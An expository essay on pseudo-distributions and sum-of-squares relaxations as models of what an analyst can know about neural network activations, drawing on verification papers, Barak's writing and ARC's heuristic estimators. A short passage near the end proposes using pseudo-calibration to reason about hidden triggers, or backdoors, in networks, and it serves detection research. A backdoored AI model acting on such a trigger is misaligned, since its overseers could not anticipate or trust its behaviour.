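# Pseudo-distributions as models of neural network activations

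## What it means to have beliefs about activations that no distribution satisfies

A pseudo-distribution acts like a probability distribution in simple calculations. It assigns an average value to every low-degree polynomial in some set of variables, and no proof of a certain limited kind can show that those averages are inconsistent. However, there may be no real probability distribution that has those averages. Mathematicians and computer scientists use pseudo-distributions mainly to approximate hard optimisation problems. It is an open question whether they also describe well what a person can know about the inside of a neural network, and few authors have written about it directly.

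Pseudo-distributions are useful because the true joint distribution of a neural network's activations is far too large to write down. Each unit in a network takes a weighted sum of the outputs of earlier units, adds a constant and applies a fixed function. The number it outputs on a given input is its activation. The weights are fixed after training, so choosing a distribution over inputs, such as the photographs a certain camera might take, determines the joint distribution over all the activations. If a network had only 300 units, and each could only be on or off, a full table of joint probabilities would need about 10^90 entries. The networks people use have many more units, and their activations vary continuously. An analyst therefore keeps only a few facts, perhaps the mean of each activation, some correlations between pairs and some inequalities that follow from the weights.

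*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) describes the same problem on a frictionless pool table. Fifteen balls start at random places on the left half, each moving at one metre per second in a random direction, and the task is to estimate the chance that most of them are on the left twenty seconds later. Tracking the joint distribution of all fifteen is hopeless, but it is easy to track each ball separately, as if they were independent, and this gives each ball almost exactly an even chance of being on either side. The example helps to motivate the paper's "heuristic estimator", a procedure that takes a quantity and a set of arguments and returns a best guess that can be revised.

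The pool-table shortcut replaces the true joint distribution with a simpler real one. An analyst could instead keep the facts without committing to any joint distribution, but would then have to decide which collections of facts to accept. The strict rule accepts only collections that some real distribution could produce, which takes a lot of computation to check. Even when the facts are just probabilities for single variables and pairs, the strict rule involves so many constraints that it impedes optimisation in practice, according to *Understanding the Behavior of Belief Propagation* (2022). Pseudo-distributions come from using a test that takes less computation but accepts some collections that no distribution satisfies.

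### A network as a system of polynomials

The cheaper tests work on polynomials, so the network first has to become a set of polynomial constraints. For one very common kind of unit this costs nothing in accuracy. A rectified linear unit, or ReLU, outputs y = max(0, x), where x is its weighted sum. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, replaced that rule with three conditions:

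y ≥ 0,  y ≥ x,  y(y − x) = 0.

The equation requires y to be 0 or x, and the inequalities require it to be the larger of the two. If x is 3, y must be 0 or 3 and at least 3, so it is 3. If x is −2, y must be 0 or −2 and at least 0, so it is 0.

They wanted to prove that no tiny change to an image could change a classifier's answer. They treated the activations of all the layers as joint unknowns, used these conditions to link each layer to the next, and let the input range over a small box around the original image. The box can also be described by polynomials, since x lies between l and u exactly when (x − l)(x − u) ≤ 0. Azuma, Kim and Yamashita (2026) write out the complete system for a network with one hidden layer in *Order-2 Tightness of Block-Sparse SOS Relaxations for One-Layer ReLU Network Verification*, and *(DNN)^2* (2026) treats any number of layers. The exactness depends on the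 ReLU being two straight pieces that meet at zero. A smooth function such as tanh satisfies no polynomial equation, so we can only bound it between polynomials.

Every solution of such a system is one complete run of the network, an input together with the activations that follow from it. A real distribution over solutions is therefore a distribution over runs. Verification researchers usually constrain the inputs only to a box, because they want a guarantee for every input in it. To describe an analyst's beliefs, one would add what the analyst knows about the input distribution, such as its means and covariances, as further constraints on averages. This step is an inference from the verification papers, which do not propose it.

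### Three variables that must all differ

Both families of test are easiest to follow on an example much smaller than a network. It has three variables x₁, x₂ and x₃, each equal to +1 or −1, and someone who believes that no two of them are equal. This belief must be false, because there are only two possible values. The example is an instance of the Max-Cut problem on a triangle. Each variable is the value at one corner, and the goal is to maximize the number of "cut" edges, which are those whose ends have different values. At most 2 edges can be cut, but the belief implies that all 3 are.

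The mathematician Ernst Specker turned the same belief into a story in 1960. *Specker's Parable of the Over-protective Seer* (Liang, Spekkens and Wiseman, 2010) retells it. A seer shows his daughter's suitors three closed boxes and asks each suitor to predict which ones contain a gem. He then has the suitor open two boxes that the suitor marked alike, both full or both empty. One always turns out to be full and the other empty. Nobody ever opens all three. A coin toss could decide which box in any one pair is full, but no way of filling all three boxes makes every pair differ.

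The Sherali-Adams relaxation turns this into a formal test. Level r requires a real probability distribution on every set of at most r variables, and any two of these local distributions must agree about the variables they share. *Subexponential LPs Approximate Max-Cut* (Hopkins, Schramm and Trevisan, 2019) illustrates this with the all-different belief, which gives each pair probability 1/2 of being (+1, −1) and 1/2 of being (−1, +1). Two pairs overlap in one variable, and both give that variable probability 1/2 of being +1, so the belief satisfies level 2 and "cuts" all 3 edges of the triangle. It fails level 3, which requires a real distribution on all three variables. On a large clique, a graph in which every two corners share an edge, the same recipe satisfies level 2 and cuts every edge, while no real assignment cuts much more than half of them.

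The same problem arises in graphical models, which describe a distribution by a network of dependencies. Belief propagation is an algorithm that estimates probabilities in these models by passing messages between neighbouring variables, and its outputs are called beliefs. *Learning unbelievable marginal probabilities* (2011) explains that these beliefs agree with one another locally but may not be the marginals of any joint distribution, which is why they are usually called pseudomarginals. On a tree, a graph without loops, local agreement guarantees that a joint distribution exists. *MAP estimation via agreement on (hyper)trees* shows that once the graph has a loop, even one as small as a triangle, the set of locally consistent tables is strictly larger than the set of tables that come from a joint distribution. A neural network contains many loops when the units of a layer share inputs.

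The sum-of-squares relaxation places conditions on averages, whereas Sherali-Adams places them on tables. The basic object in sum-of-squares is a pseudo-expectation of degree d, a linear rule Ẽ that gives a number to every polynomial of degree at most d. According to Kothari, O'Donnell and Schramm (2018), in *SOS lower bounds with hard constraints*, Ẽ must give the constant 1 the value 1, never give a negative value to the square of a polynomial of degree at most d/2, and, for variables that equal ±1, treat xᵢ² as 1 wherever it occurs. The sum-of-squares relaxation of degree d is the set of all pseudo-expectations that also respect the constraints of the problem. For ±1 variables, one can always write a pseudo-expectation as a weighted sum over real assignments. The pseudo-distribution is the table of these weights, which add up to 1 and some of which may be negative.

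In these terms the all-different belief gives each variable the mean 0 and each product xᵢxⱼ the average −1. The moment matrix collects the averages of products. Leaving out the row and column for the constant 1, which contain only zeros apart from their shared corner, it looks like this:

```
 1  −1  −1
−1   1  −1
−1  −1   1
```

The average of (x₁ + x₂ + x₃)² is the sum of all nine entries of the matrix, 3 − 6 = −3. No square can have a negative average, so the belief fails at degree 2. Equivalently, (1, 1, 1) is an eigenvector of the matrix with eigenvalue −1, but the moment matrix of a pseudo-expectation must be positive semidefinite, which means it has no negative eigenvalues.

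If each product has average m, the nine entries add up to 3 + 6m, which is non-negative only when m ≥ −1/2. An edge counts as cut with probability (1 − m)/2, so degree 2 allows up to 3 × 3/4 = 9/4 cut edges. Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026), in *Mathematics of Data Science*, illustrate this number with three arrows in a plane at 120 degrees to one another, which is as far apart as three arrows can all be. They also show that degree 4 permits squares of polynomials that contain products, such as 1 + x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + x₃x₁. Because xᵢ² = 1, the square of this polynomial simplifies to four times the original polynomial. The averages of the three products must therefore add up to at least −1, which lowers the limit to 2 cut edges, the true maximum.

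One can work out by hand a signed table over the eight assignments for each of these cases, if all three variables play the same part:

| Belief | Average of each product | Weight on each of the 2 all-equal assignments | Weight on each of the 6 others | Edges cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best at level-2 Sherali-Adams | −1 | −1/4 | 1/4 | 3 |
| Best at degree-2 sum-of-squares | −1/2 | −1/16 | 3/16 | 9/4 |
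| Best real distribution | −1/3 | 0 | 1/6 | 2 |

An all-equal assignment cuts no edges and every other assignment cuts exactly two, so the average can exceed two only if the all-equal assignments have negative total probability. The polynomial (1 + x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + x₃x₁)/4 equals 1 on those assignments and 0 on all others, so its expected value is their total probability. Under the degree-2 belief, that value is −1/8. The degree-2 rules allow this because they only require squares of linear expressions to have nonnegative expected values.

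Some distributions do have the averages in the middle row, but none of them takes only the values +1 and −1. Steurer (2014) points out in *SUM-OF-SQUARES method and approximation algorithms I* that for any pseudo-distribution, some Gaussian distribution has the same means and covariances. Here, that Gaussian has three variables with a correlation of −1/2 between each pair. Constraints on averages and constraints on every single outcome can therefore each be satisfiable alone but not together.

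Sum-of-squares degrees do not correspond directly to Sherali-Adams levels. Degree-2 sum-of-squares does better than level-2 Sherali-Adams on the triangle, but it allows some negative probabilities that level 2 rules out. For example, degree 2 allows two ±1 variables to each have mean 1/2 while their product has mean −1/2, which implies a probability of −1/8 that both variables are −1. Steurer's slides show that a degree-d pseudo-distribution looks like a real distribution on any d/2 variables, because any non-negative function of those variables is the square of a polynomial of degree at most d/2. Degree 2r is therefore at least as strict as level r.

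### One unit

A single ReLU is enough to produce the same effect in a network. Suppose the analyst knows only that the weighted sum x has mean 0 and variance 1, and wants to know about the activation y. The relevant moment matrix, which *On the Tightness of Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial Examples* (2020) sets out, is the 3-by-3 table of averages of products of 1, x and y. For one run with definite numbers this matrix has rank one, meaning that every row is a multiple of the first. The relaxation drops that condition and keeps positive semidefiniteness. The ReLU's three conditions now bind only the averages:

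Ẽ[y] ≥ 0,  Ẽ[y] ≥ Ẽ[x],  Ẽ[y²] = Ẽ[xy].

Let Ẽ[y], Ẽ[y²] and Ẽ[xy] all be 0. Every condition holds and the matrix is positive semidefinite, so this belief about an activation passes the degree-2 tests. But no distribution satisfies it. If the square of a real y averaged 0, y would be 0 on almost every input, and x, which cannot exceed y, would be at most 0 on those inputs. Since x has mean 0, it would also have to be 0 on almost every input, which contradicts its variance of 1.

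The same conditions also keep Ẽ[y] from exceeding 1/2, and a real distribution reaches that value when x is −1 or +1 with equal probability. If x is normally distributed, the mean of y is about 0.40. The relaxation gives the analyst only the range from 0 to 1/2, which contains the right answer but doesn't show where in the range it lies.

Kothari and colleagues make a distinction that helps explain the odd result at zero. A pseudo-expectation can satisfy a constraint on average, or it can satisfy it exactly, meaning that the constraint still holds after multiplication by any polynomial the degree allows. Their example is a sum of n variables, each 0 or 1, that averages n/2 without having to equal n/2 every time. At degree 2, the ReLU equation can't be multiplied by a non-constant polynomial because it already has degree 2, and the inequality y ≥ x can't be multiplied by a non-constant square.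 At degree 4, y − x can be multiplied by (x + t)² for any number t. If y is 0 throughout, the average of this product is −Ẽ[x³] − 2t, which is negative when t is large enough, so the belief violates the inequality.

### Proofs on the other side

These tests may look arbitrary, but they are the exact counterpart of a way of proving things. A sum-of-squares proof that a polynomial is non-negative, as Raghavendra, Schramm and Steurer (2019), in *High-dimensional estimation via sum-of-squares proofs*, define it, is an identity. It writes the polynomial as a sum of squares plus further squares that multiply the constraints. Checking one takes no insight, only a comparison of coefficients. On the triangle, with "cut" for the number of cut edges, both sum-of-squares bounds have proofs of one line:

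9/4 − cut = ((x₁ + x₂ + x₃)/2)²

2 − cut = (1 + x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + x₃x₁)²/8

*Query complexity in expectation* (2014) describes Sherali-Adams proofs as non-negative combinations of products of literals, where a literal is a 0-or-1 variable or its negation. If zᵢ is 1 when xᵢ is +1 and 0 when xᵢ is −1, then 2 − cut = 2z₁z₂z₃ + 2(1 − z₁)(1 − z₂)(1 − z₃). Each product has three factors, which is why Sherali-Adams proves that the cut is at most 2 at level 3 but not at level 2.

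A refutation is a sum-of-squares proof of something absurd, an identity that sets −1 equal to a sum of squares and constraint terms. Raghavendra and colleagues show that a refutation of degree d and a pseudo-expectation of degree d cannot both exist, because applying the pseudo-expectation to both sides gives −1 on the left and a sum of terms that are non-negative by definition on the right. For ±1 variables, Steurer also states the converse, that if there is no refutation of degree d, there is a pseudo-distribution of degree d. So nobody can refute the averages in a degree-d pseudo-expectation with an argument of that degree. Steurer describes this limitation as something accepted in exchange for tractability, since a relaxation can only enforce "efficiently checkable knowledge" about solutions. Reading this as a theory of what a limited analyst may reasonably believe requires an argument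 beyond the duality theorem.

Duality also gives a way to search. Sherali-Adams becomes a linear program, and sum-of-squares becomes a semidefinite program, which is linear optimisation over positive semidefinite matrices. With n variables, the program for level or degree d has size roughly n to the power O(d), so each increase in d multiplies the work by a power of n. For a network of 1,000 units, the degree-2 moment matrix has about a million entries, which is manageable. The degree-4 matrix has a row for each of the 501,501 monomials of degree at most 2, and about 250 billion entries. For sum-of-squares, the running time of n to the power O(d) is also only a rule of thumb. Kothari and colleagues mention observations that it is not clear whether one can definitely solve these programs exactly.

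At a high enough level, a pseudo-distribution over ±1 variables is a real distribution. For Sherali-Adams with n variables, this holds at level n by definition. For sum-of-squares, Steurer notes that it holds at degree 2n, because the polynomial that singles out one assignment has degree n, and the average of its square, which is that assignment's weight, cannot be negative. Computing at that degree takes more work than listing all 2^n assignments. The general guarantee is weaker for activations, which are real numbers rather than signs. Azuma and colleagues cite a theorem that the bounds descend to the true value as the degree goes to infinity, provided that the feasible set is closed and bounded and the constraints meet a technical condition. The bounds may not reach that value at any finite degree.

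### What one can ask about an event

An analyst may want to know whether any input can cause a certain event, such as an output exceeding a threshold. This is a different question from how often the event happens over the distribution of inputs, or whether a particular run is unusual, and the answers can differ greatly. Christiano and colleagues ask whether some 256-bit input to SHA-256, a standard hash function with 256 output bits, makes all the output bits zero. If we presume that the intermediate values are independent, every output is equally likely, and a given input gives all zeros with probability 2^−256. But there are 2^256 inputs, so if their outputs are independent too, the chance that at least one of them gives all zeros is about 1 − 1/e, or 63 per cent. Such an input probably exists, but sampling inputs at random would almost never find it. A run that did produce all zeros would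 need an explanation, whether or not we already believed such an input existed.

Relaxations were built for questions about whether any input has a given property. Raghunathan and colleagues compute an upper limit on how far an attacker could push the score of a wrong class above that of the right one. If the limit is below zero, no attack within the box works. If it is above zero, an attack may or may not exist, because the pseudo-expectation that reaches the limit may not correspond to any input. For questions about averages or frequencies, a relaxation with constraints on the input distribution gives a range, as it did for the mean of the single ReLU. Getting one number from that range requires a further rule, whereas heuristic estimators are designed to produce one directly.

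Judging whether a particular run is unusual also requires an idea of how much activations normally vary and which of them vary together. Each activation in a run can lie well inside its usual range while the combination breaks a correlation that holds in nearly all other runs. A list of ranges for single units would not reveal this, but a moment matrix contains the pairwise averages needed to detect it.

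### Whose beliefs

So far, "belief" has meant the analyst's belief about the network. People also speak of the network's own beliefs about the world, such as the probability of rain that a weather model outputs or the probability that a language model gives to a statement. The two kinds of belief are largely unrelated. Suppose a model gives rain tomorrow a probability of 70 per cent and, when someone rephrases the question, gives a dry day 40 per cent. Its forecasts are incoherent, but an analyst can still hold an ordinary distribution over how often it outputs such a pair. Conversely, a network's forecasts may obey the laws of probability while its thousands of activations depend on one another in ways that an analyst can describe only by averages that match no known distribution.

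Specialists add a third usage. Kothari and colleagues write, with their own quotation marks, that sum-of-squares "thinks" a certain random logical formula is satisfiable when it almost certainly is not. They mean that sum-of-squares cannot refute the formula at the degree in question. This usage is closest to the analyst's sense of belief, since it concerns what someone with limited means of proof could rule out. It implies nothing about whether the weights of any trained network store probabilities in this form.

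## The case for pseudo-distributions as the beliefs of a limited reasoner

The duality between refutations and pseudo-expectations shows that certain averages are hard to refute, but that alone is a poor reason to believe them. The computer scientist Boaz Barak (2015) gave a better reason in *A different type of pseudo*. He argued that someone without the time to work out an answer is uncertain about it, and that pseudo-distributions can express this kind of uncertainty but ordinary distributions cannot.

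### A formula with one solution

Barak starts from the dispute between frequentists and Bayesians about what a probability is. Frequentists define it as how often something happens over many trials. They think it makes no sense to say that the 10^(10^10)-th digit of π has a 10 per cent chance of being 7, because the digit either is 7 or isn't. Bayesians define probability as a degree of belief, and would gladly bet on 7 at 11 to 1. The definition of π contains all the information needed to determine the digit, so Bayesians are uncertain only because nobody can carry the calculation that far.

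His main example is a logical formula made of clauses, each of which requires at least one of a few true-or-false variables to take a certain value. Suppose exactly one assignment of values satisfies every clause. The formula determines that assignment, so a standard Bayesian analysis puts all the probability on it. But finding it may take impractically long, and until then it seems reasonable to say, for example, that the seventh variable is true with probability 60 per cent.

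Barak proposes a rule to make such statements precise. Whenever a limited observer can deduce that some function T of the solution is at least α, the observer's average for T must be at least α. The only real distribution that obeys this rule puts all its weight on the solution. Any observer can deduce that the solution satisfies every clause, because the clauses are part of the formula, so each clause must hold with probability 1. The distribution therefore can't give any weight to an assignment that violates a clause.

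However, the rule applies only to averages, so a pseudo-distribution can obey it too. Some of its weights can be negative as long as the observer can't prove that they are. *Computation-Utility-Privacy Tradeoffs in Bayesian Estimation* (2026) still defines pseudo-distributions this way, replacing the requirement of non-negative weights with a set of low-degree tests.

A small example is a formula with four variables, each +1 or −1, that requires the product of any three of them to be +1. Each of these four requirements amounts to four ordinary clauses. Any two requirements share a pair of variables, which forces the other two variables to be equal. So all four are equal, and the only solution is +1 throughout. An observer who can only think about three variables at a time can't compare two requirements, because together they involve all four variables. For any three variables, this observer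 can spread belief evenly over the four assignments whose product is +1. Every pair of variables is then equally likely to take each of its four combinations, so the beliefs about different triples agree on the variables they share and pass level 3 of Sherali-Adams. These beliefs satisfy every requirement with probability 1 but give each variable only an even chance of being +1.

One table of weights that produces this belief gives 1/4 to the solution, 1/4 to each of the four assignments with exactly three −1s, and −1/4 to the assignment with four −1s. Degree-4 sum-of-squares removes the uncertainty. The squares of x₁x₂ − x₃ and x₁x₂ − x₄ both average 2 − 2 = 0, so x₃ and x₄ must agree. Similar steps put every variable at +1.

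The argument assumes that beliefs must satisfy every clause with certainty. An observer could instead keep an ordinary distribution and accept some violations. Someone who treats all the variables as independent coin tosses gives each clause of three variables a 7/8 probability of being satisfied. Whether negative weights or violated clauses are worse depends on how the beliefs are used. A negative weight on a single assignment does no harm if nobody ever asks for that assignment's probability, and a violated clause does little harm if the quantity of interest barely depends on it.

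### Primes

Barak also wondered whether pseudo-distributions could help formalize how number theorists reason about primes. The primes are fixed, but number theorists often treat them as random, giving a number near N a probability of about 1/ln N of being prime. If x and x + 2 were independently prime, there would be about N/(ln N)² pairs of primes below N that differ by 2. Christiano and colleagues use this example to show why such estimates must stay open to revision. The same reasoning predicts equally many pairs that differ by 1, an estimate that must be revised once we notice that one of any two consecutive numbers is even. For pairs that differ by 2, the known corrections raise the estimate by about 30 per cent.

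The usual formal version is the Cramér model, which replaces the primes with a random set that includes each x with probability 1/ln x. Christiano and colleagues object that people decide informally when to trust it. There is also no safe general way to add corrections, because someone who may prove any property of the primes and then treat them as a random set with that property can reach any conclusion they like.

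Barak, Hopkins and colleagues (2016) returned to the random model of the primes in a remark in *A Nearly Tight Sum-of-Squares Lower Bound for the Planted Clique Problem*. Number theorists can improve this model by requiring that the set contain no multiples of 2, 3, 5 and so on up to some bound. The remark treats such facts as the part a limited observer can infer, and the rest as random even though it is fully determined. Neither this remark nor Barak's earlier post constructs a pseudo-distribution over sets of primes, so the idea remains a suggestion.

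### What a heuristic estimator should do

Christiano and colleagues arrive at a similar object, the heuristic estimator, by a different route. A proof verifier takes a statement and a proposed proof, and either settles whether the statement is true or leaves the question open. The heuristic estimator always returns a number. It takes a set of arguments because a later argument can undermine an earlier one. In *Research update*, the Alignment Research Center adds that the estimator only combines the arguments it receives and doesn't search for its own.

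A bad estimator is easy to design. Suppose the arguments are proofs of upper and lower bounds, and the estimator returns the midpoint of the best bounds. Let A and B each be 0 or 1, with definitions so complicated that nobody can prove anything else about them. The estimator then returns 1/2 for each of AB, A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B). These four quantities always add up to 1, but their estimates add up to 2.

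Christiano and colleagues therefore list six properties that a good estimator should have:

- The estimate of a constant is that constant.
- The estimate of aX + bY is a times the estimate of X plus b times the estimate of Y.
- If there is a proof that X ≥ 0, some matching argument keeps the estimate of X from being negative, whatever other arguments come with it.
- An argument that is irrelevant to X doesn't change the estimate of X.
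- Repeating or reordering the arguments makes no difference.
- If the arguments give no reason to think that X and Y are related, the estimate of XY is the product of their estimates.

The authors knew of no estimator with all six properties. They deliberately left out a seventh property, that each new argument should bring the estimate closer to the truth. Suppose A, B and C are each +1 or −1 and seem equally likely to be either, so the best guess for their sum is 0. A proof that A = 1 raises the guess to 1. If B and C are both −1, the sum is −1, so the valid proof has moved the guess further from the truth.

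### From the properties to a pseudo-expectation

Three of these properties are enough to turn an estimator into a pseudo-expectation. Let x₁, …, xₙ be the activations of a network on a random input. Fix the set of arguments, and write Ẽ[p] for the estimate of the average of a polynomial p in the activations, of degree at most d. The rule for constants gives

Ẽ[1] = 1,

and the second property makes Ẽ linear. If q has degree at most d/2, then q² is visibly a square, which already proves that it is non-negative, so respect for proofs gives

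Ẽ[q²] ≥ 0.

These are the defining conditions of a pseudo-expectation. The network's equations add constraints in the same way. For a ReLU with weighted sum x and output y, the polynomial f = y(y − x) is always 0. For any polynomial p, one can then prove fp ≥ 0 and −fp ≥ 0, so Ẽ[fp] must be 0 if fp has degree at most d. Likewise, an inequality g ≥ 0 gives Ẽ[gq²] ≥ 0 for any polynomial q such that gq² has degree at most d. The estimates therefore lie in the sum-of-squares relaxation of degree d.

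Conversely, *Symmetrized Fourier Analysis of Convex Relaxations for Combinatorial Optimization Problems* (Jones, 2022) shows that a pseudo-expectation of degree d respects every sum-of-squares proof of that degree, by the same step that rules out refutations. For example, (X − Ẽ[X])² is a square, so Ẽ[X²] is at least Ẽ[X]², and a reasoner using a pseudo-expectation will never report a negative variance.

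The derivation has a gap. As Christiano and colleagues state it, respect for proofs guarantees a nonnegative estimate for a square only after someone has supplied the argument for that square. There are infinitely many squares, so an estimator could satisfy the property and still give a negative value to a square for which no one had supplied an argument. To close the gap, the estimator has to check all squares of low degree automatically. This is feasible because a single test of whether the moment matrix is positive semidefinite covers all of them. The derivation is an inference from their list, although an appendix to their paper comes close to it.

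Christiano and colleagues explain in that appendix that their own candidate, cumulant propagation, has every property on the list except respect for proofs, and that it often gives squares negative averages. Replacing a negative estimate with 0 would be a poor fix because it discards the information behind the estimate and, in its simple form, breaks linearity. They regard respect for sum-of-squares proofs as a "major step" towards their general goal of making the presumption of independence precise. They call the proof system powerful and flexible, and they suspect that the negative averages are closely connected to another fault of their method, which is that it can give probabilities outside 0 to 1.

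A footnote gives as a further reason that moments which pass the sum-of-squares test are the moments of an actual distribution. For a single variable, this is true if squares of every degree pass. With several variables it needs extra conditions, and at a fixed degree it fails, as the triangle of unequal signs showed.

Their hardest test case is the permanent of a positive semidefinite matrix, a sum with one term for every way of reordering the columns. The permanent can be written as a sum of squares, so it is never negative. But the sum of only some of its terms can be negative, and they knew of no fast way to turn such a partial sum into a reasonable estimate of the whole.

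In 2022 the Alignment Research Center called this problem its research priority for formalizing the presumption of independence. According to its *ARC progress update* (2025), it has since reorganised its work around understanding the outputs of neural networks better than random sampling allows, which is a more concrete goal and closer to applications.

### Pseudo-calibration on the planted clique problem

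Barak and colleagues found a general way to construct a pseudo-expectation. They worked on random graphs in which a coin toss decides whether each pair of vertices shares an edge. A clique is a set of vertices that all share edges. In a random graph with n vertices, the largest clique has about 2 log₂ n vertices, or at most about 40 if n is a million. In the planted clique problem, someone adds a clique of size ω to such a graph and others try to find it. Brute force can find it once ω is somewhat above 2 log₂ n, but the best known fast algorithms need ω to be at least a constant fraction of √n, where √n is 1,000 if n is a million.

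Suppose Alice plants a clique in a graph, sends Bob the graph, and asks him for the probability that vertex 17 belongs to the clique. The graph almost certainly determines the clique, so with unlimited time Bob would answer 0 or 1. With little time he can answer ω/n, which is *calibrated* because it equals the true frequency across all the graphs Alice might send. He can do better if he notices that vertex 17 has unusually many neighbours. Barak and colleagues describe their pseudo-expectation as a "best effort" by someone in Bob's position, but say it isn't even close to the true conditional expectations.

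The construction begins with the planted model, a distribution over pairs (G, x). Each vertex i joins the clique with probability ω/n, and xᵢ is 1 if it joins and 0 if it doesn't. For each pair of vertices e, G_e is +1 if they share an edge and −1 if they don't. Pairs inside the clique always share an edge, and every other pair shares one independently with probability 1/2.

The authors then require Bob's answers to match this model on every simple question, even when the graph he receives is purely random and contains no large clique. Written out, the condition is

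average over random G of Ẽ_G[f(G, x)] = average over planted (G, x) of f(G, x),

for every polynomial f of low degree in both G and x. They call this *pseudo-calibration*. For an observer with unlimited time it would make no sense, since such an observer would see that the clique doesn't exist. Barak, in *Bayesianism, frequentism, and the planted clique*, a later essay on the same result, asks in its title whether algorithms "believe in unicorns".

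Requiring Ẽ_G to also be a low-degree polynomial in G determines its values almost completely. Let x_S be the product of xᵢ over a set S of vertices, so that it equals 1 when all of S lies in the clique. Any function of the graph is a weighted sum of products χ_T(G), where χ_T(G) is the product of the signs G_e over a set T of pairs. In a random graph, different products are uncorrelated, so the coefficient of χ_T in Ẽ_G[x_S] is the average of χ_T(G)·Ẽ_G[x_S] over random graphs. By pseudo-calibration, this equals the average of χ_T(G)·x_S in the planted model.

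That average is easy to calculate. If every vertex in S and every vertex touched by T is in the clique, then χ_T(G)·x_S is 1. If some vertex in S is missing, x_S is 0. If T contains a pair outside the clique, a coin toss decides its sign and the average is again 0. The coefficient is therefore the probability that all these vertices are in the clique. With V(T) for the vertices touched by T, the formula is

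Ẽ_G[x_S] = Σ_T (ω/n)^|V(T) ∪ S| · χ_T(G),

where the sum covers every T for which V(T) ∪ S has at most τ vertices. The authors then divide by Ẽ_G[1], which is close to 1.

The theorem needs a larger τ, but setting τ = 2 shows what kind of beliefs come out. For a single vertex, before the final division,

Ẽ_G[xᵢ] = ω/n + (ω/n)² · (neighbours of i − non-neighbours of i).

With a million vertices and ω = 100, the starting probability is 1 in 10,000. A vertex with 500 more neighbours than average, which is a typical deviation, gets 1.1 in 10,000. For a pair, the formula gives (ω/n)²(1 + G_ij). This is 0 when i and j don't share an edge, as it should be, since they can't both belong to a clique.

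An older pseudo-distribution, by Feige and Krauthgamer, incorporates facts that are certain, such as the 0 for unconnected pairs, but not weak evidence such as the number of neighbours. It is also incoherent, because at degree 4 it gives some square a negative average once ω is well above n^(1/3). Repairing the faulty polynomials one family at a time worked at degree 4 but not at degree 6, because each repair created new failures. Pseudo-calibration makes all the corrections at once.

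Barak and colleagues proved that this works. There is a constant c such that, for large n, if

ω ≤ n^(1/2 − c√(d/log n)),

then almost every random graph has a degree-d pseudo-distribution over cliques of size ω. For any fixed degree the exponent approaches 1/2 as n grows. So sum-of-squares can't rule out a clique of nearly √n vertices in a graph whose largest has about 2 log₂ n. Most of the paper goes into proving that squares get non-negative averages. The authors split the moment matrix into simpler pieces and show that the positive pieces outweigh the rest. The errors from each round are too large to ignore, so they have to treat the errors in the same way, again and again.

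The method reproduces Grigoriev's earlier construction for random systems of equations like the four-variable example above, and *Positivity-preserving extensions of sum-of-squares pseudomoments over the hypercube* (2020) describes it as the only broadly applicable technique of its kind for random problems. But it doesn't guarantee a valid pseudo-expectation. *Nonlinear Random Matrices and Applications to the Sum of Squares Hierarchy* (2023) calls it "intriguing but poorly understood", since researchers have to verify positivity separately for each problem. Jones found that it fails on sparse random graphs unless one removes certain terms from the sum.

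### The same recipe for a network

For a neural network, the weights would take the place of the graph, and the activations the place of the clique. An analyst knows the weights, and they determine the distribution of activations once the input distribution is given, but working that distribution out takes too long. The planted model would draw random weights W and a random input, run the network and record the activations x. Jones gives the general formula for such cases:

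Ẽ[p(x)] = Σ_α E_planted[p(x)·χ_α(W′)] · χ_α(W) / E_random[χ_α(W′)²].

Here the χ_α are uncorrelated polynomials in the weights, the sum stops at degree τ, and W′ is a fresh draw of the weights. As before, we then divide by Ẽ[1].

Unlike in the clique problem, every network really does have activations, so the weights can have the same distribution in the planted and random models. The formula then gives the degree-τ polynomial in the weights that is the best least-squares fit, across random networks, to the true average of p(x). For example, a ReLU with many independent, normally distributed inputs of variance 1 has a true mean output of about 0.40|w|, where |w| is the length of its weight vector. With random normal weights of typical length 1 and τ = 2, the formula gives roughly 0.20(1 + |w|²). If |w|² is 1.2, the estimate is 0.439 and the true value is 0.437.

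A closer parallel to the missing clique would be a hidden trigger, an input that causes some rare event and that a given network might not have. The planted model could generate networks with such a trigger, and the analyst would then form beliefs about an ordinary random network as if it came from that model. If those beliefs passed the degree-d tests, no sum-of-squares proof of that degree could rule out a trigger in the network.

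Both constructions are extrapolations from the clique problem, and nobody seems to have published either. The applications in *Machinery for Proving Sum-of-Squares Lower Bounds on Certification Problems* (2020) are typical of the field: finding a hidden signal in a noisy array of numbers, a sparse direction in data, and a slightly denser patch in a random graph.

One obstacle is that pseudo-calibration needs a distribution over weights. The clique theorem holds for almost all random graphs but does not guarantee the result for any particular graph, and an analyst usually has one network, whose weights come from training. The proofs of positivity also rely on independent random entries. Jones reports no good way to extend his methods even to a random unit vector, whose entries are only slightly dependent. The entries of a trained weight matrix can be far more dependent.

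### A set of beliefs or a best guess

A relaxation defines a set of acceptable beliefs but doesn't single one out. Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with three variables X, Y and Z, each with mean 0 and variance 1. X and Y have covariance 0.9, as do Y and Z, but nobody has calculated the covariance of X and Z. Setting it to 0 would give (X − 2Y + Z)² an average of −1.2. Positive semidefiniteness rules this out but allows any covariance from 0.62 to 1.

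To choose within that range, the authors favour maximum entropy, which picks the most uncertain distribution that fits the known facts. Here it gives 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The rule can fail when the known facts include higher moments. If X has mean 0, variance 1, no skew and a very large fourth moment, no distribution that fits has the greatest entropy. A nearly normal distribution can match these moments by putting a tiny probability on an enormous value, and as that probability shrinks, the entropy keeps rising and the sixth moment goes to infinity. In other cases a maximum exists, but the authors don't know how to approximate it in a reasonable time.

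Maximum entropy can also mislead when one applies it to the relaxation itself. Take again a single ReLU whose weighted sum x has mean 0 and variance 1. At degree 2 the mean m of its output y could be anything from 0 to 1/2. A natural rule is to choose the averages whose matching Gaussian has the greatest entropy, which means making the determinant of the covariance matrix as large as possible. If s is the average of y², which must equal the average of xy, that determinant is

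s − s² − m².

It is largest when s = 1/2 and m = 0. If x is normally distributed, this s is exactly right, but the true mean is about 0.40, and m = 0 is the worst value in the allowed range. No real output could have these averages, because a quantity that is never negative and averages 0 must always be 0, which would make s = 0 too. Maximising the entropy of x first and then applying the ReLU gives the right value for both, but it requires going back to a real distribution.

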